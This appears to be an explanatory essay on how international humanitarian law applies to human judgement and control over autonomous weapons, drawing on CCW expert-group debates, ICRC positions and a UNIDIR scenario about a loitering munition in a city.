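# Requirements on human-machine interaction in international humanitarian law: prospects and obstacles

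## What is meant by the quality of human-machine interaction in weapons?

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight. Since 2014 governments have discussed whether it should also set rules for how people work with autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack a target without further human action. People still design the weapon, test it, choose where to send it and switch it on. Diplomats call all of this human-machine interaction. They disagree about how much of it the law should require, when it should happen and how good it has to be.

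Three rules of IHL govern attacks. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

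Proportionality requires a person to make a moral judgement, because nobody can explain where the tipping point between harm and advantage lies, as *Killer Robots* (2013) points out. The paper, by Article 36, a British non-profit group that works on the control of weapons, adds that lawyers and states disagree even about what counts as harm and what counts as advantage. The group's later *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019) notes that the rule of proportionality binds the people who attack, not machines. The useful question is therefore whether those people can still fulfil the rule when a machine picks the target, though critics of autonomous weapons often complain instead that a machine cannot apply it.

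### Two weapons already in service

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that navies mount on warships as a last defence against missiles. An incoming missile may leave the crew only seconds to respond. In automatic mode, the gun's radar searches the air around the ship, a computer compares the speed and course of each object with preset criteria, and the gun fires at any object that meets them. The crew decide when to turn on automatic mode and can stop the firing, but nobody selects the individual targets.

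The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensor detects a target. It homes in on the emissions of air-defence radars. The crew programme the search area before launch, and the aircraft dives onto a radar with a matching signal. At launch, the crew may not know which radar it will hit or when, and the signal carries no information about who is near the antenna.

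Both weapons fit the definition of an autonomous weapon, but their crews are in very different positions. The gun protects a small space around a ship whose crew are present and watching. The munition may search a wide area for a long time, out of its crew's sight. Article 36 observed that the case for the lawfulness of ship-mounted anti-missile systems rests on the operator both understanding how the sensor works and controlling where and for how long it runs. The crew of a radar-seeking munition may understand its sensor just as well but still know much less about the place where it is operating.

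The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines autonomous weapon systems much like the definition above, but distinguishes further categories. Autonomous systems that people can interrupt before the damage becomes unacceptable, such as the Phalanx, are "operator-supervised". A "semi-autonomous" weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. A Harpy launched against whatever radars may be in an area is therefore autonomous. It would come close to being semi-autonomous if the crew had one known radar in mind, and timed and placed the search so that the sensor would probably find nothing else. The classification thus depends partly on how people use the weapon.

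### From "meaningful human control" to "quality and extent"

The main forum for discussing human-machine interaction in weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally under the treaty in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which first met in 2017. All parties may take part, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups also attend. The group works by consensus, so a few delegations can keep a word out of its texts. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, provisionally characterises the weapons by their ability to "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This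 wording was still in dispute in 2026.

"Meaningful human control" entered the debate through an April 2013 paper by the NGO Article 36 that was critical of British policy. Ministers had assured Parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described it as "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The note considered this lawful provided that the controlling system properly assessed the principles of IHL. Article 36 replied that some person always sets some parameters of a mission, so a promise of "human control" excludes almost nothing, and it added "meaningful" to mark a threshold.

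The group also proposed what the threshold should contain. Operators and planners need information about the target area, why an object was identified as a target, the mission's aims, and the weapon's effects in that area, including longer-term effects. An operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Article 36 applied these requirements to the *individual attack*. One attack may include several targets, but control is no longer meaningful if a weapon proceeds to a series of attacks that each require a new assessment of target and context.

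People soon dropped that qualifier. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that people had begun to use the phrase without saying whether the control was over the weapon system, its critical functions (selecting and engaging targets) or individual attacks. The choice matters because an armed force that has tested a weapon thoroughly and can withdraw it from service controls the weapon system, but may still have nobody who controls, or even knows about, a particular strike.

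The United States had settled on its own phrase a few months before Article 36 published. Since November 2012, Directive 3000.09 has required designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It gives no figure or test for what is appropriate, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity in the 2023 edition. An article in War on the Rocks, a US defence outlet, stresses that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon. For many of them, it requires senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. In the same month, a Senate committee endorsed a bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment"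 into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

In 2019, states in the expert group disagreed over which vocabulary to use. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that most states spoke of "human control", while Australia and the United States objected that "control" could have different and even contradictory meanings. Other delegations proposed alternatives, including human supervision, human involvement and human authority. The American delegation eventually had "human control" removed as a stand-alone phrase from the group's report. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, also named France, Russia and the United Kingdom among those who opposed using the phrase in a new guiding principle that the expert group was drafting.

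The term "human-machine interaction" prevailed, probably because it commits nobody to very much. In 2018 the group had agreed on ten possible guiding principles, including that IHL applies fully to these weapons and that accountability cannot pass to machines. In 2019 it added only principle (c), and the treaty's parties endorsed all eleven that November. Under principle (c), as published in the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019), human-machine interaction "may take various forms" and may occur at various stages of a weapon's life cycle. It "should ensure" that the potential use of these weapons "is in compliance with applicable international law, in particular IHL". To determine "the quality and extent of human-machine interaction", states should consider several factors, including the "operational context" and the features and abilities of the whole weapon system.

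The principle makes compliance with the law the purpose of human-machine interaction. It also makes the amount and kind of interaction depend on circumstances, without setting a minimum. Article 36 called the principle a useful addition, but only as a placeholder for more substantial work. It also pointed out that "operational context" could mean anything from one specific operation to the mere fact that the system will be used at sea.

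States continued to disagree over terminology after principle (c). Human Rights Watch (2020) counted at least three-quarters of states as focusing on human control in that year's discussions. UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* records that in 2022 the British government chose the term "context-appropriate human involvement" and accepted that weapons that attack without it would be unacceptable. By 2023 the expert group had made more progress on specific measures than on terminology. According to Digital Watch, the group used that year's report to call for limits on the types of target and on the duration and scope of operations, and for adequate training of operators.

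### Interaction, judgement and control

The debate is easier to follow if one distinguishes between interaction, judgement and control. *Interaction* is the broadest term. It covers any human influence on what a weapon does, regardless of quality, including that of the engineer who chooses the test conditions, the lawyer who reviews the design, the commander who draws the search area and the operator who aborts a strike. *Judgement* is a person's mental evaluation of whether an attack would be lawful, which requires information and time. *Control* is power over what the weapon does, which a person can have without using it wisely.

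A person can exercise judgement over the use of a weapon without keeping control of it, or have control without enough information to judge. Suppose an officer studies an area carefully, concludes that a strike on the radars there would be lawful, and launches a loitering munition that has no link back to its crew. The officer has exercised judgement, but if a bus full of civilians stops beside one of the radars an hour later, nobody has the control to act on a new judgement. An operator with a working abort button and a screen that shows only a moving dot has control but hardly any basis for judging.

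One disagreement is about how close in time human judgement must be to the attack. According to the GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), several delegations held that human control depends on the ability to intervene after activation. Others answered that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can intervene, and some noted that many existing weapons allow no real-time supervision at all. A gunner indeed cannot recall a shell, but the shell lands within a minute or so in a place the gunner chose, whereas a loitering munition may circle for hours. This longer delay is a reason for the view, also in the chair's summary, that a judgement must be made reasonably close in time to the attack to remain valid.

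Control also need not wait for the moment of firing. UNIDIR's *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) lists three modes that diplomats now widely recognise: control on the weapon's parameters, control on the environment of use, and control through human-machine interaction during use. People can exercise much of this before launch, for instance by restricting the weapon to certain targets or by sending it only where civilians are absent. (UNIDIR's third mode uses "interaction" in a narrower sense than principle (c), which covers the whole life cycle. Readers of these documents have to watch for the shift.)

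"Quality" has no agreed definition either. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of experts critical of these weapons, used it for something that training and design can ensure. They treated the question of which decisions only the operator may take as separate and more crucial. Principle (c) does not make this distinction. On a natural reading, "extent" refers to how often and for how long people take part, and "quality" refers to how good their involvement is: what they know, how much time they have, whether they understand the machine, and whether their decision affects what it does.

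### In the loop and on the loop

The popular labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" do not answer these questions. A person is in the loop if the weapon attacks only after that person approves the target, and on the loop if the weapon attacks by itself while the person watches and can stop it. If nobody can do either, people are out of the loop. The crew of a Phalanx in automatic mode is on the loop, and the crew of a Harpy that has no link to them is out of the loop.

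Labels such as "in the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's position in the sequence from detection to firing, but not how well that person can judge an attack. An operator who approves a new target every few seconds, without learning why the software proposed it, is in the loop but fails Article 36's requirement of information. A commander who sends a munition into a stretch of sea that holds only enemy warships is out of the loop after launch, but may have judged that attack far better. Several of the Pentagon's design rules concern this quality of judgment and apply whatever the label. Trained operators must find the interface easy to understand, the system must give them clear feedback on its status, and they must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

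The *War on the Rocks* article goes further and proposes dropping the language of loops altogether, because it falsely implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack. The article would replace it with "human judgment", exercised when someone authorises force before a weapon is deployed. The criticism of the labels is sound, but the replacement places the decisive human act before deployment, and some delegations doubt that a judgement made that early can still hold when the weapon strikes.

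### A duty to ensure, or a ban

A rule about human-machine interaction could be a prohibition or a positive obligation. A state complies with a prohibition, such as the one in the CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons, by abstaining. A positive obligation requires a state or a person to do or ensure something, and compliance takes effort every time the situation arises. IHL already contains such obligations, including the duty to do what is feasible to verify a target. For a positive obligation, someone must also define how much is enough, which is why the meaning of "meaningful" or "appropriate" matters so much.

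In 2012, the NGO Article 36 called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. A year later, it made that ban part of a broader positive obligation to keep every individual attack under meaningful human control. The ban follows from this obligation because nobody may use a weapon that cannot be used under such control. The obligation also governs the use of weapons that remain legal.

How far a ban on autonomous weapons differs from a requirement of human control depends on how the weapons are defined. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". If the absence of control is part of the definition, banning the weapons and requiring control have much the same effect.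 The effects differ under the Pentagon's definition, which depends on whether an operator has to intervene again after activation. A Phalanx is then an autonomous weapon, even though its crew may well control it adequately. A ban on all autonomous weapons would remove it from ships, while a control requirement would allow it and regulate its use.

In 2019 the expert group's chair recorded two ways of combining the forms. States could require direct human control and list specific exceptions, or require control qualified by "meaningful" or another adjective and add specific prohibitions. The chair noted that any policy option, binding or not, would raise the question of what type and degree of human responsibility, judgement or control to require.

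## Does existing humanitarian law already require human judgement in an attack?

No general rule of IHL explicitly requires a person to choose the target of an attack. Governments negotiated the main rules in the 1970s, when they could assume that a person would. Whether the law nevertheless requires human judgement is a question of interpretation, and the answer depends largely on what counts as one attack and when it begins.

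Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, India, Israel and Türkiye, among others, never joined it, but they are still bound by customary law, which consists of rules that states follow because they believe they must. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting IHL, published a numbered list of customary rules in 2005. The list covers nearly all of the Protocol's rules on attacks. For example, an ICRC outline pairs Article 57, on precautions, with Rules 15 to 21.

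### What each rule demands, and of whom

| Provision of Additional Protocol I | What it demands | Whom it addresses | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances | The state that develops or acquires the weapon | Disputed |
| Article 48 | Distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives | The parties to the conflict | 1, 7 |
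| Article 51(4) | Launch no indiscriminate attack | Nobody by name | 11–13 |
| Article 51(5)(b) | Launch no attack that may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm | Nobody by name | 14 |
| Article 52 | Attack only military objectives; in case of doubt, presume that a normally civilian object is civilian | Nobody by name | 7–10 |
| Article 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians | Nobody by name | 15 |
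| Article 57(2)(a) | Verify targets, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, refrain from disproportionate attacks | "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" | 16–18 |
| Article 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it is unlawful | Nobody by name | 19 |
| Article 57(2)(c) and 57(3) | Warn civilians where circumstances permit; where several targets offer a similar advantage, choose the least dangerous to civilians | Nobody by name | 20, 21 |

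Article 51(4) covers three kinds of indiscriminate attack: those not aimed at a specific military objective, those using a weapon that cannot be aimed at one, and those using a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A requisitioned lorry can meet both conditions while the army uses it to carry soldiers, but becomes a civilian object again when the army gives it back.

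Only Article 57(2)(a) refers to individual people. The treaty does not specify who must cancel an attack or to whom its illegality must become apparent. According to CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a guide from a NATO-accredited centre for cyber defence, lawyers must carefully determine what each precaution requires of those who plan, decide on and carry out an attack.

The customary versions are worded differently. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), a UNIDIR collection of fictional military situations for legal exercises, reproduces the customary rule on the choice of weapons. That rule binds "each party to the conflict" and does not mention people who plan or decide. An argument that rests on the words "those who plan or decide" is therefore weaker against states that never joined the Protocol.

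### What a weapons review can settle

Article 36 requires human judgement long before an attack, because a state must assess whether it could use a new weapon lawfully. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a reviewer must be able to anticipate how an autonomous weapon will operate in its normal or expected circumstances of use. If the weapon is so opaque that nobody can understand, predict or explain its output, nobody can direct it at a specific military objective. The ICRC considers such a weapon indiscriminate by nature, because using it is "tantamount to blind firing". It expects the same conclusion to apply to weapons whose machine-learning software changes how they function during an attack, and possibly to swarms whose collective behaviour their users can predict only as a range of probabilities.

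A modification that affects how a weapon selects or engages targets calls for a new review. Repeating the review is manageable for a gun with a new fuse, but hard for software that developers update every few weeks or that continues to learn in the field. Governments are still working out the procedure. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a third expert meeting on the subject, which Australia convened in Geneva.

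However, a review only determines whether a weapon is capable of lawful use and under what conditions. Reviewers may approve a radar-seeking munition for use at sea or over an empty desert, but an officer can still launch it into a city. The reviewers can attach a condition that forbids this, but they cannot weigh the harm against the advantage of a strike that nobody has yet planned.

### The argument for an implied requirement

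Those who find a requirement of human judgement in the existing rules reason roughly as follows:

1. Article 57 places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".
2. To fulfil these duties, someone must make evaluations that depend on the circumstances of the attack.
3. The law binds people and cannot bind machines, so people remain responsible for these evaluations.
4. People can make them only if they can foresee and limit the effects of the particular attack. The law therefore requires that somebody can.

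The wording of Article 57 supports a requirement for human judgement less strongly than it first seems to. It identifies who is responsible for the precautions, but not how they must reach their conclusions. On the opposing reading, the article requires an analysis before an attack, whether by a person or by software, and software may one day do it as well as people or better. Some states also declared, when they joined the Protocol, that certain precautions concern only commanders above a particular level. These states still assume a human decision-maker, but their position may place the judgement with a headquarters far from the weapon and its operator.

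Almost nobody disputes that IHL binds people. The ICRC reasons that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so IHL can work only through human decisions and actions. Marco Sassòli, a Swiss scholar of IHL who is fairly open to autonomous weapons, wrote in 2014 that IHL is addressed only to human beings. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American military lawyers who in 2013 defended autonomous weapons against calls for a ban, argued that people still make the relevant judgements when they programme a weapon and decide to launch it.

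Commanders who are responsible for an evaluation need not perform every part of it, but there is disagreement about which parts they can leave to a machine. They already rely on software to estimate how far a blast will reach, and nobody thinks this breaks the law. The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to comply with the law. Its opponents could agree that humans must assess the machine's processes but deny that they must also determine whether the attack is lawful. On that view, a commander who has good grounds to trust the machine's target recognition has met the legal requirement. A 2021 legal study by Vincent Boulanin and colleagues at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, treated the question as unsettled.

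The ICRC gives examples in which the same outward behaviour has different legal meanings. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected from attack, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses protection for the duration of the act. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like one who is about to shoulder a weapon. Some states, including Belgium and France, read a white flag as surrender, while others, including Canada and the United States, read it as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC concludes that only people can reliably assess such contexts, and that it is hard to imagine using autonomous weapons against people in realistic combat without a significant risk of violations.

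These examples concern people, and the case is weaker for some objects. An incoming missile or an enemy submarine is a military objective by its nature and remains one from minute to minute. The ICRC itself finds a lower risk there. Its claim about human reliability also depends partly on the current state of technology, so better software could make it outdated. Sassòli pointed out that the military advantage of destroying a particular target depends on the attacker's own plans and on how the fighting develops elsewhere, which better sensors would not reveal. The attacker's troops may need a bridge in the afternoon that was worth destroying in the morning, and someone has to update the weapon when that changes.

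The final step, that somebody must be able to foresee and limit the effects, also has support outside Article 57. If commanders launch a weapon without knowing what could set it off, they cannot be directing it at a specific military objective, and Article 51(4) prohibits the attack. This argument does not depend on any theory about machines and judgement. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that searches for a certain type of troop carrier. Activating it where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) identifies the prohibition in Article 51(4) as the source of the expert group's 2026 wording on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit.

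The argument therefore establishes that, before releasing the weapon, a person must have sound reasons to expect that its strikes will be lawful. Schmitt and Thurnher could agree with that. It does not establish that the person must know the individual target, because that depends on what "attack" means.

### How long before the strike may the judgement be made?

Article 49(1) of the Protocol defines an attack as any act of violence against the enemy, including one committed in defence. The decision, the act and the effect of a rifle shot fall within about a second, but they can be hours apart with a munition that circles for three hours and releases several warheads. The definition does not specify whether the attack starts when the crew launch the munition or when its sensor detects something, or whether three hits count as one attack or three.

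The ICRC acknowledges that views diverge. It proposes that each time the weapon selects and engages a specific person or object, whether with one strike or several at once, counts as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. At that moment, users must be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make will be lawful, anywhere in its search area, for as long as it is active and whatever triggers it. They must also allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. Nobody can do this for a wide area with many possible triggers. The ICRC therefore concludes that users can comply only if there are strict limits on the types of target and the conditions in which the weapon operates.

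It chooses activation partly on the grounds that people must make the legal assessments and, with an autonomous weapon, can make them only before activation. This reasoning assumes that the law requires human assessment, so it cannot be evidence that the law does. It also applies less well to weapons supervised by an operator who can intervene, because that operator can continue assessing after activation. The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have such an operator.

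Its other reason is an analogy with mines. Under the CCW's amended protocol on mines, adopted in 1996, several rules that usually apply to attacks take effect when a mine is laid. The analogy supports activation as the starting point, but it also counts against requiring a recent judgement. A mine may lie in the ground for months, so if a judgement at the time of laying is enough, general IHL can hardly set a short limit on the time between judgement and effect.

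When states wanted to limit how long mines could stay active, they wrote the limit into a treaty. A 1907 Hague convention required unanchored naval mines to become harmless at most an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. The 1996 protocol added requirements for fencing and monitoring, and limited how long certain mines could stay active. Most states then decided that this was still not enough for anti-personnel mines, and banned them in 1997. This history is better evidence that states can agree on specific limits than that the general rules already contain them.

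It is more workable to treat an attack as starting when the weapon is activated than when its sensor finds a target, even though the ICRC's argument for activation is partly circular. If the attack started when the sensor found a target and a person had to decide on it then, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful, including the Phalanx. Without that requirement, Article 57(2)(a) would bind no one when the attack began.

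Whether an operation counts as one attack or several matters most for proportionality. Suppose a commander releases munitions against four radars, three in empty fields and one beside a block of flats. If this is a single attack, the commander may weigh the harm at the flats against the advantage of destroying all four radars. If it is four attacks, the strike beside the flats needs its own justification. Ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, hold that attackers should assess military advantage from the attack as a whole, and the American military manual states the same view.

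The ICRC accepts part of this. When loitering munitions hit several radars as part of a concerted attack on one air-defence system, the user may judge each strike in light of what the whole attack will achieve. But the whole attack must be a finite event with defined limits, and unrelated strikes do not become one attack just because the same launch started them. Article 51(5)(a) supports this limit by prohibiting bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective.

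Even with an agreed starting point, the law does not specify in minutes or hours how long a judgement remains valid. It requires attackers to do what is "feasible", meaning practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. The ICRC adds that attackers must use timely information, and collect and analyse it up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. How long a judgement remains valid therefore depends on how fast the relevant facts change. It may be acceptable to rely on one for several hours over open sea that only warships use, but a few minutes may be too long in a street market. William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, accepted that planners can take the necessary precautions before a mission if they restrict the area and period of the search enough for their conclusions to remain valid.

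The duty to cancel an attack, however, continues after launch. On a narrow reading, it applies only if someone learns that the attack has become unlawful and can still stop it, so a gunner who cannot recall a shell breaks no rule. The ICRC reads the duty more broadly, arguing that instructions issued before an attack cannot be sufficient precautions on their own, because otherwise the treaty would not contain a continuing duty to cancel. It therefore wants designers to let users monitor and deactivate autonomous weapons, or else to include an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism.

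The ICRC's strongest legal basis here is the duty to choose weapons that minimise civilian harm. An attacker who could not abort an attack is not excused merely because the chosen weapon had no abort function. If another available weapon would have allowed a person to intervene, and using it was feasible and would have reduced the harm, the attacker may have had to use it. This duty depends on which weapons the attacker has. An army with several kinds of munition may have to choose the one with a data link, while an army whose munitions all lack one has fewer feasible options. Both must still refrain from disproportionate attacks.

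### A judgement that goes out of date

One scenario from Persi Paoli and colleagues shows how these rules work together. Two fictional states, Alpha and Beta, are at war. Beta has placed a mobile air-defence launcher among the residential and mixed-use blocks of Beta Prime, a crowded city. Its radar transmits only briefly, and its crew often move it through narrow streets and disguise it by imitating civilian communication signals. One afternoon, Alpha detects several short but confirmed transmissions. Its commanders fear that if they wait for a clearer identification, the launcher will move to a part of the city where it is harder to hit. They have authority to attack only the launcher and its radar.

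The compendium gives favourable, adverse and uncertain versions of each condition. Its users choose the weapon and decide whether the attack is lawful. Suppose conditions are favourable at 15:00. Readings from several sensors place the launcher within the same block, and few civilians are nearby. Alpha's commander sends a loitering munition to search the surrounding district for the radar's signal. The launcher is a military objective by nature, and the expected harm to a few passers-by is not excessive compared with the advantage of making the airspace usable again. The commander's judgement is therefore lawful for a strike at that place and time.

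At 15:15 the radar stops transmitting and the launcher drives off. At 15:40 the launcher transmits again from beside an apartment building, in a street full of people on their way home. The signal matches the munition's target profile, so the munition dives. The commander's judgement about distinction is still correct because the launcher is still a military objective, but the judgement about proportionality no longer is, because it was based on the street being nearly empty. If the munition had homed in on a rooftop antenna with a similar signal, the judgement about distinction would have been wrong too.

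Whether the commander broke the law depends first on what was foreseeable. The proportionality rule concerns the harm an attacker expects, so an unexpected disaster is not in itself a violation. But Alpha knew that the launcher moved often and that civilian traffic in the city was heavy. On the ICRC's approach, the commander had to assess at 15:00 the strikes the munition might make at 15:40, several streets away. The commander's judgement was sound for an immediate strike, but not for the longer and wider search the commander launched. The launch might have been lawful if the commander had restricted the munition to one block and ten minutes and set it to self-destruct afterwards.

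Now suppose that Alpha did impose those limits, but within the ten minutes a fire alarm sends a building's occupants into the street beside the launcher. No reasonable commander would have predicted this, and the launch remains lawful. The duty to cancel requires an operator with a working link and a clear picture to call off the strike if the expected harm has become excessive. If Beta has jammed the link, nobody on Alpha's side learns of the crowd. Under the narrow reading, there is no violation, but the ICRC would ask whether Alpha could feasibly have used a weapon that kept a person informed.

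In another of the compendium's situations, an attack on a supply convoy in the mountains, enemy jamming may cut the data link, and delay may leave autonomous systems as the only feasible means of attack. Militaries want autonomy partly for such cases, when a person is least able to correct an outdated judgement. If the judgement made at launch cannot cover the foreseeable changes either, the existing rules require the commander not to attack.

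For the launcher in the city, Persi Paoli and colleagues ask what could keep the proportionality assessment valid immediately before each strike, but do not specify whether a person or the weapon should update it. In a third situation, a strike on troops massing near a border, they ask how far IHL requires a human operator to make this assessment, "if at all". A UN research institute thus still treats the question as open after more than a decade of diplomacy.

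### Can the Martens clause fill the gap?

Critics of autonomous weapons also invoke a more general principle, the Martens clause, named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. It now appears in Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I and in other treaties. Under the clause, in cases that treaties do not cover, civilians and combatants remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

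Human Rights Watch has argued since 2012 that the Martens Clause counts against fully autonomous weapons, even if no specific rule prohibits them, because letting machines decide to kill offends humanity and public conscience. The International Court of Justice gave this argument some support in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons by calling the clause an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology. Schmitt replied that the clause, by its own terms, applies only where treaty law is absent, and that many treaty rules already govern attacks with any weapon.

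Schmitt's objection is strong against treating the Martens Clause as a ban in its own right. Nobody has settled how to measure public conscience, and states have usually prohibited weapons by negotiating treaties. The clause is more useful as an aid to interpretation. If Article 57 can be read either as keeping a person answerable for the particular attack or as not doing so, the clause is a reason to prefer the first reading. However, it cannot establish how recent a commander's judgement must be. The ICRC leaves the clause outside the scope of its legal analysis, which does not seem to depend on it.

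### What the law requires and where it is silent

Under existing law, commanders may not release a weapon whose effects they cannot direct and limit. They must do everything feasible to verify the target and must weigh the expected civilian harm. They cannot escape responsibility by saying that the machine chose. Anyone who can stop an attack must do so if they learn that it has become unlawful. These duties rule out some uses of autonomous weapons, especially long searches in populated areas for loosely defined targets. They apply even without a new treaty, which lends some support to the governments that consider existing law sufficient.

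In 2019 the expert group also concluded by consensus that human judgement is essential to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. Its reports do not bind states, and the conclusion does not specify whose judgement is required or when. In 2024 and 2025 UNIDIR studied how governments and experts apply IHL to autonomous weapons. Persi Paoli and colleagues report that many of the differences the study found go back to older disputes about IHL, which the weapons amplify. States may not be ready to agree on one interpretation, but many are interested in concrete measures to help users comply.

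The law does not expressly require a person to see or approve each target. It sets no maximum time between judgement and strike, sets no minimum amount of information for the operator, and does not require every weapon to have an abort function. The ICRC derives several limits from the general rules, but in its working paper it also describes some of the prohibitions and restrictions it seeks as additional to existing IHL. A commander who confines a munition to ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea and an operator who watches a ship's gun with a hand on the switch may both comply with the law, which has no rule favouring either form of involvement.

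## What must a person know and be able to do to control an autonomous weapon?

People can control an autonomous weapon by limiting its search in advance or by watching it and stepping in. A standard for whether they have enough control must fit both methods. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, proposed a standard with two parts. Users must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the specific place where they use it. They must also exercise judgement and intent over the use of force, meaning that they really influence what the weapon does in the specific attack.

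The study drew on a June 2019 workshop in Stockholm, where experts disagreed about whether better technology could remove much of the need for human control. Both sides still accepted three types of control as a minimum: over the weapon's settings, over its environment, and through human-machine interaction during the attack. It may therefore be easier to agree on what control involves in practice than on its legal basis.

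### Knowing the weapon and the place

An autonomous weapon attacks whatever matches its target profile, a set of features that its sensors can measure. Boulanin and colleagues mention heat, weight, density, speed, electromagnetic signals and images. Users have to know which targets the profile should match and what else matches it. For a Harpy, that means other transmitters with a similar signal. This is harder to know for a munition that recognises vehicles in camera images, because its software learned from examples which features to look for, and nobody has written them down. Persi Paoli and colleagues therefore suggest that people who use their scenarios ask what data the developers trained the weapon on and how they measured its performance.

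International debates often use "transparency" to cover several properties of a weapon. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, includes explainability, understandability, predictability and reliability among them. A weapon is reliable if it rarely fails at its task. It is predictable if users can foresee what it will do in given conditions, and explainable if someone can give the reasons for what it did. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) described the usual expectation that AI should do what people expect, and do so "for intelligible reasons".

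A weapon can function predictably and still have unpredictable effects. An anti-vehicle mine follows one simple rule, but the soldiers who lay it do not know which vehicle will drive over it. Boulanin and colleagues say the same of software that follows fixed rules, because the consequences of any output depend on the circumstances at the moment of the strike.

Explainability is the most demanding of these conditions. Article 36 discusses making it a legal requirement, under the name "explicability", and notes that this would prohibit some kinds of system. The case for it is that test results show how often a weapon fails, but not why. Suppose software learned to recognise tanks from photographs in which most stood on muddy ground. It might do well in tests on similar photographs and then attack muddy tractors. Testers who could see which features the software relied on would find the fault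 before anyone launched the weapon.

An army could answer that a weapon nobody can explain is still predictable enough if it has passed many tests and is used only under the conditions tested. This argument is stronger for a ship's missile defence, whose targets are few and distinctive, than for a weapon that searches for targets on land, where the weather, the season and the local vehicles vary.

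Reviewers need to be able to explain how a weapon functions, but Boulanin and colleagues do not expect every user to know its inner workings. Users need to understand enough to foresee what the weapon will do and the consequences. Shallow knowledge still becomes a problem when something goes wrong, because operators struggle to work out what the machine is doing. Engineers call this "automation surprise". Article 36's *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* found several core elements of control in the expert group's draft, but no requirement that users adequately understand the system.

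Users also need to know which civilians and civilian objects are in the area, and how that may change while the weapon is active. In its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) calls for a commander or operator to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" when starting a specific attack. Taken literally, this would also rule out most artillery fire, since walls and smoke hide people from sensors. Reasonable certainty is a more workable standard, though it leaves open how much uncertainty is reasonable.

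### Limits set before launch

Even well-informed users will not foresee every failure. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI-powered weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions and that their performance can degrade over time. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote a UNIDIR report on data problems in autonomous systems, called their ways of failing "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Limits set in advance help by containing the damage from failures nobody predicted.

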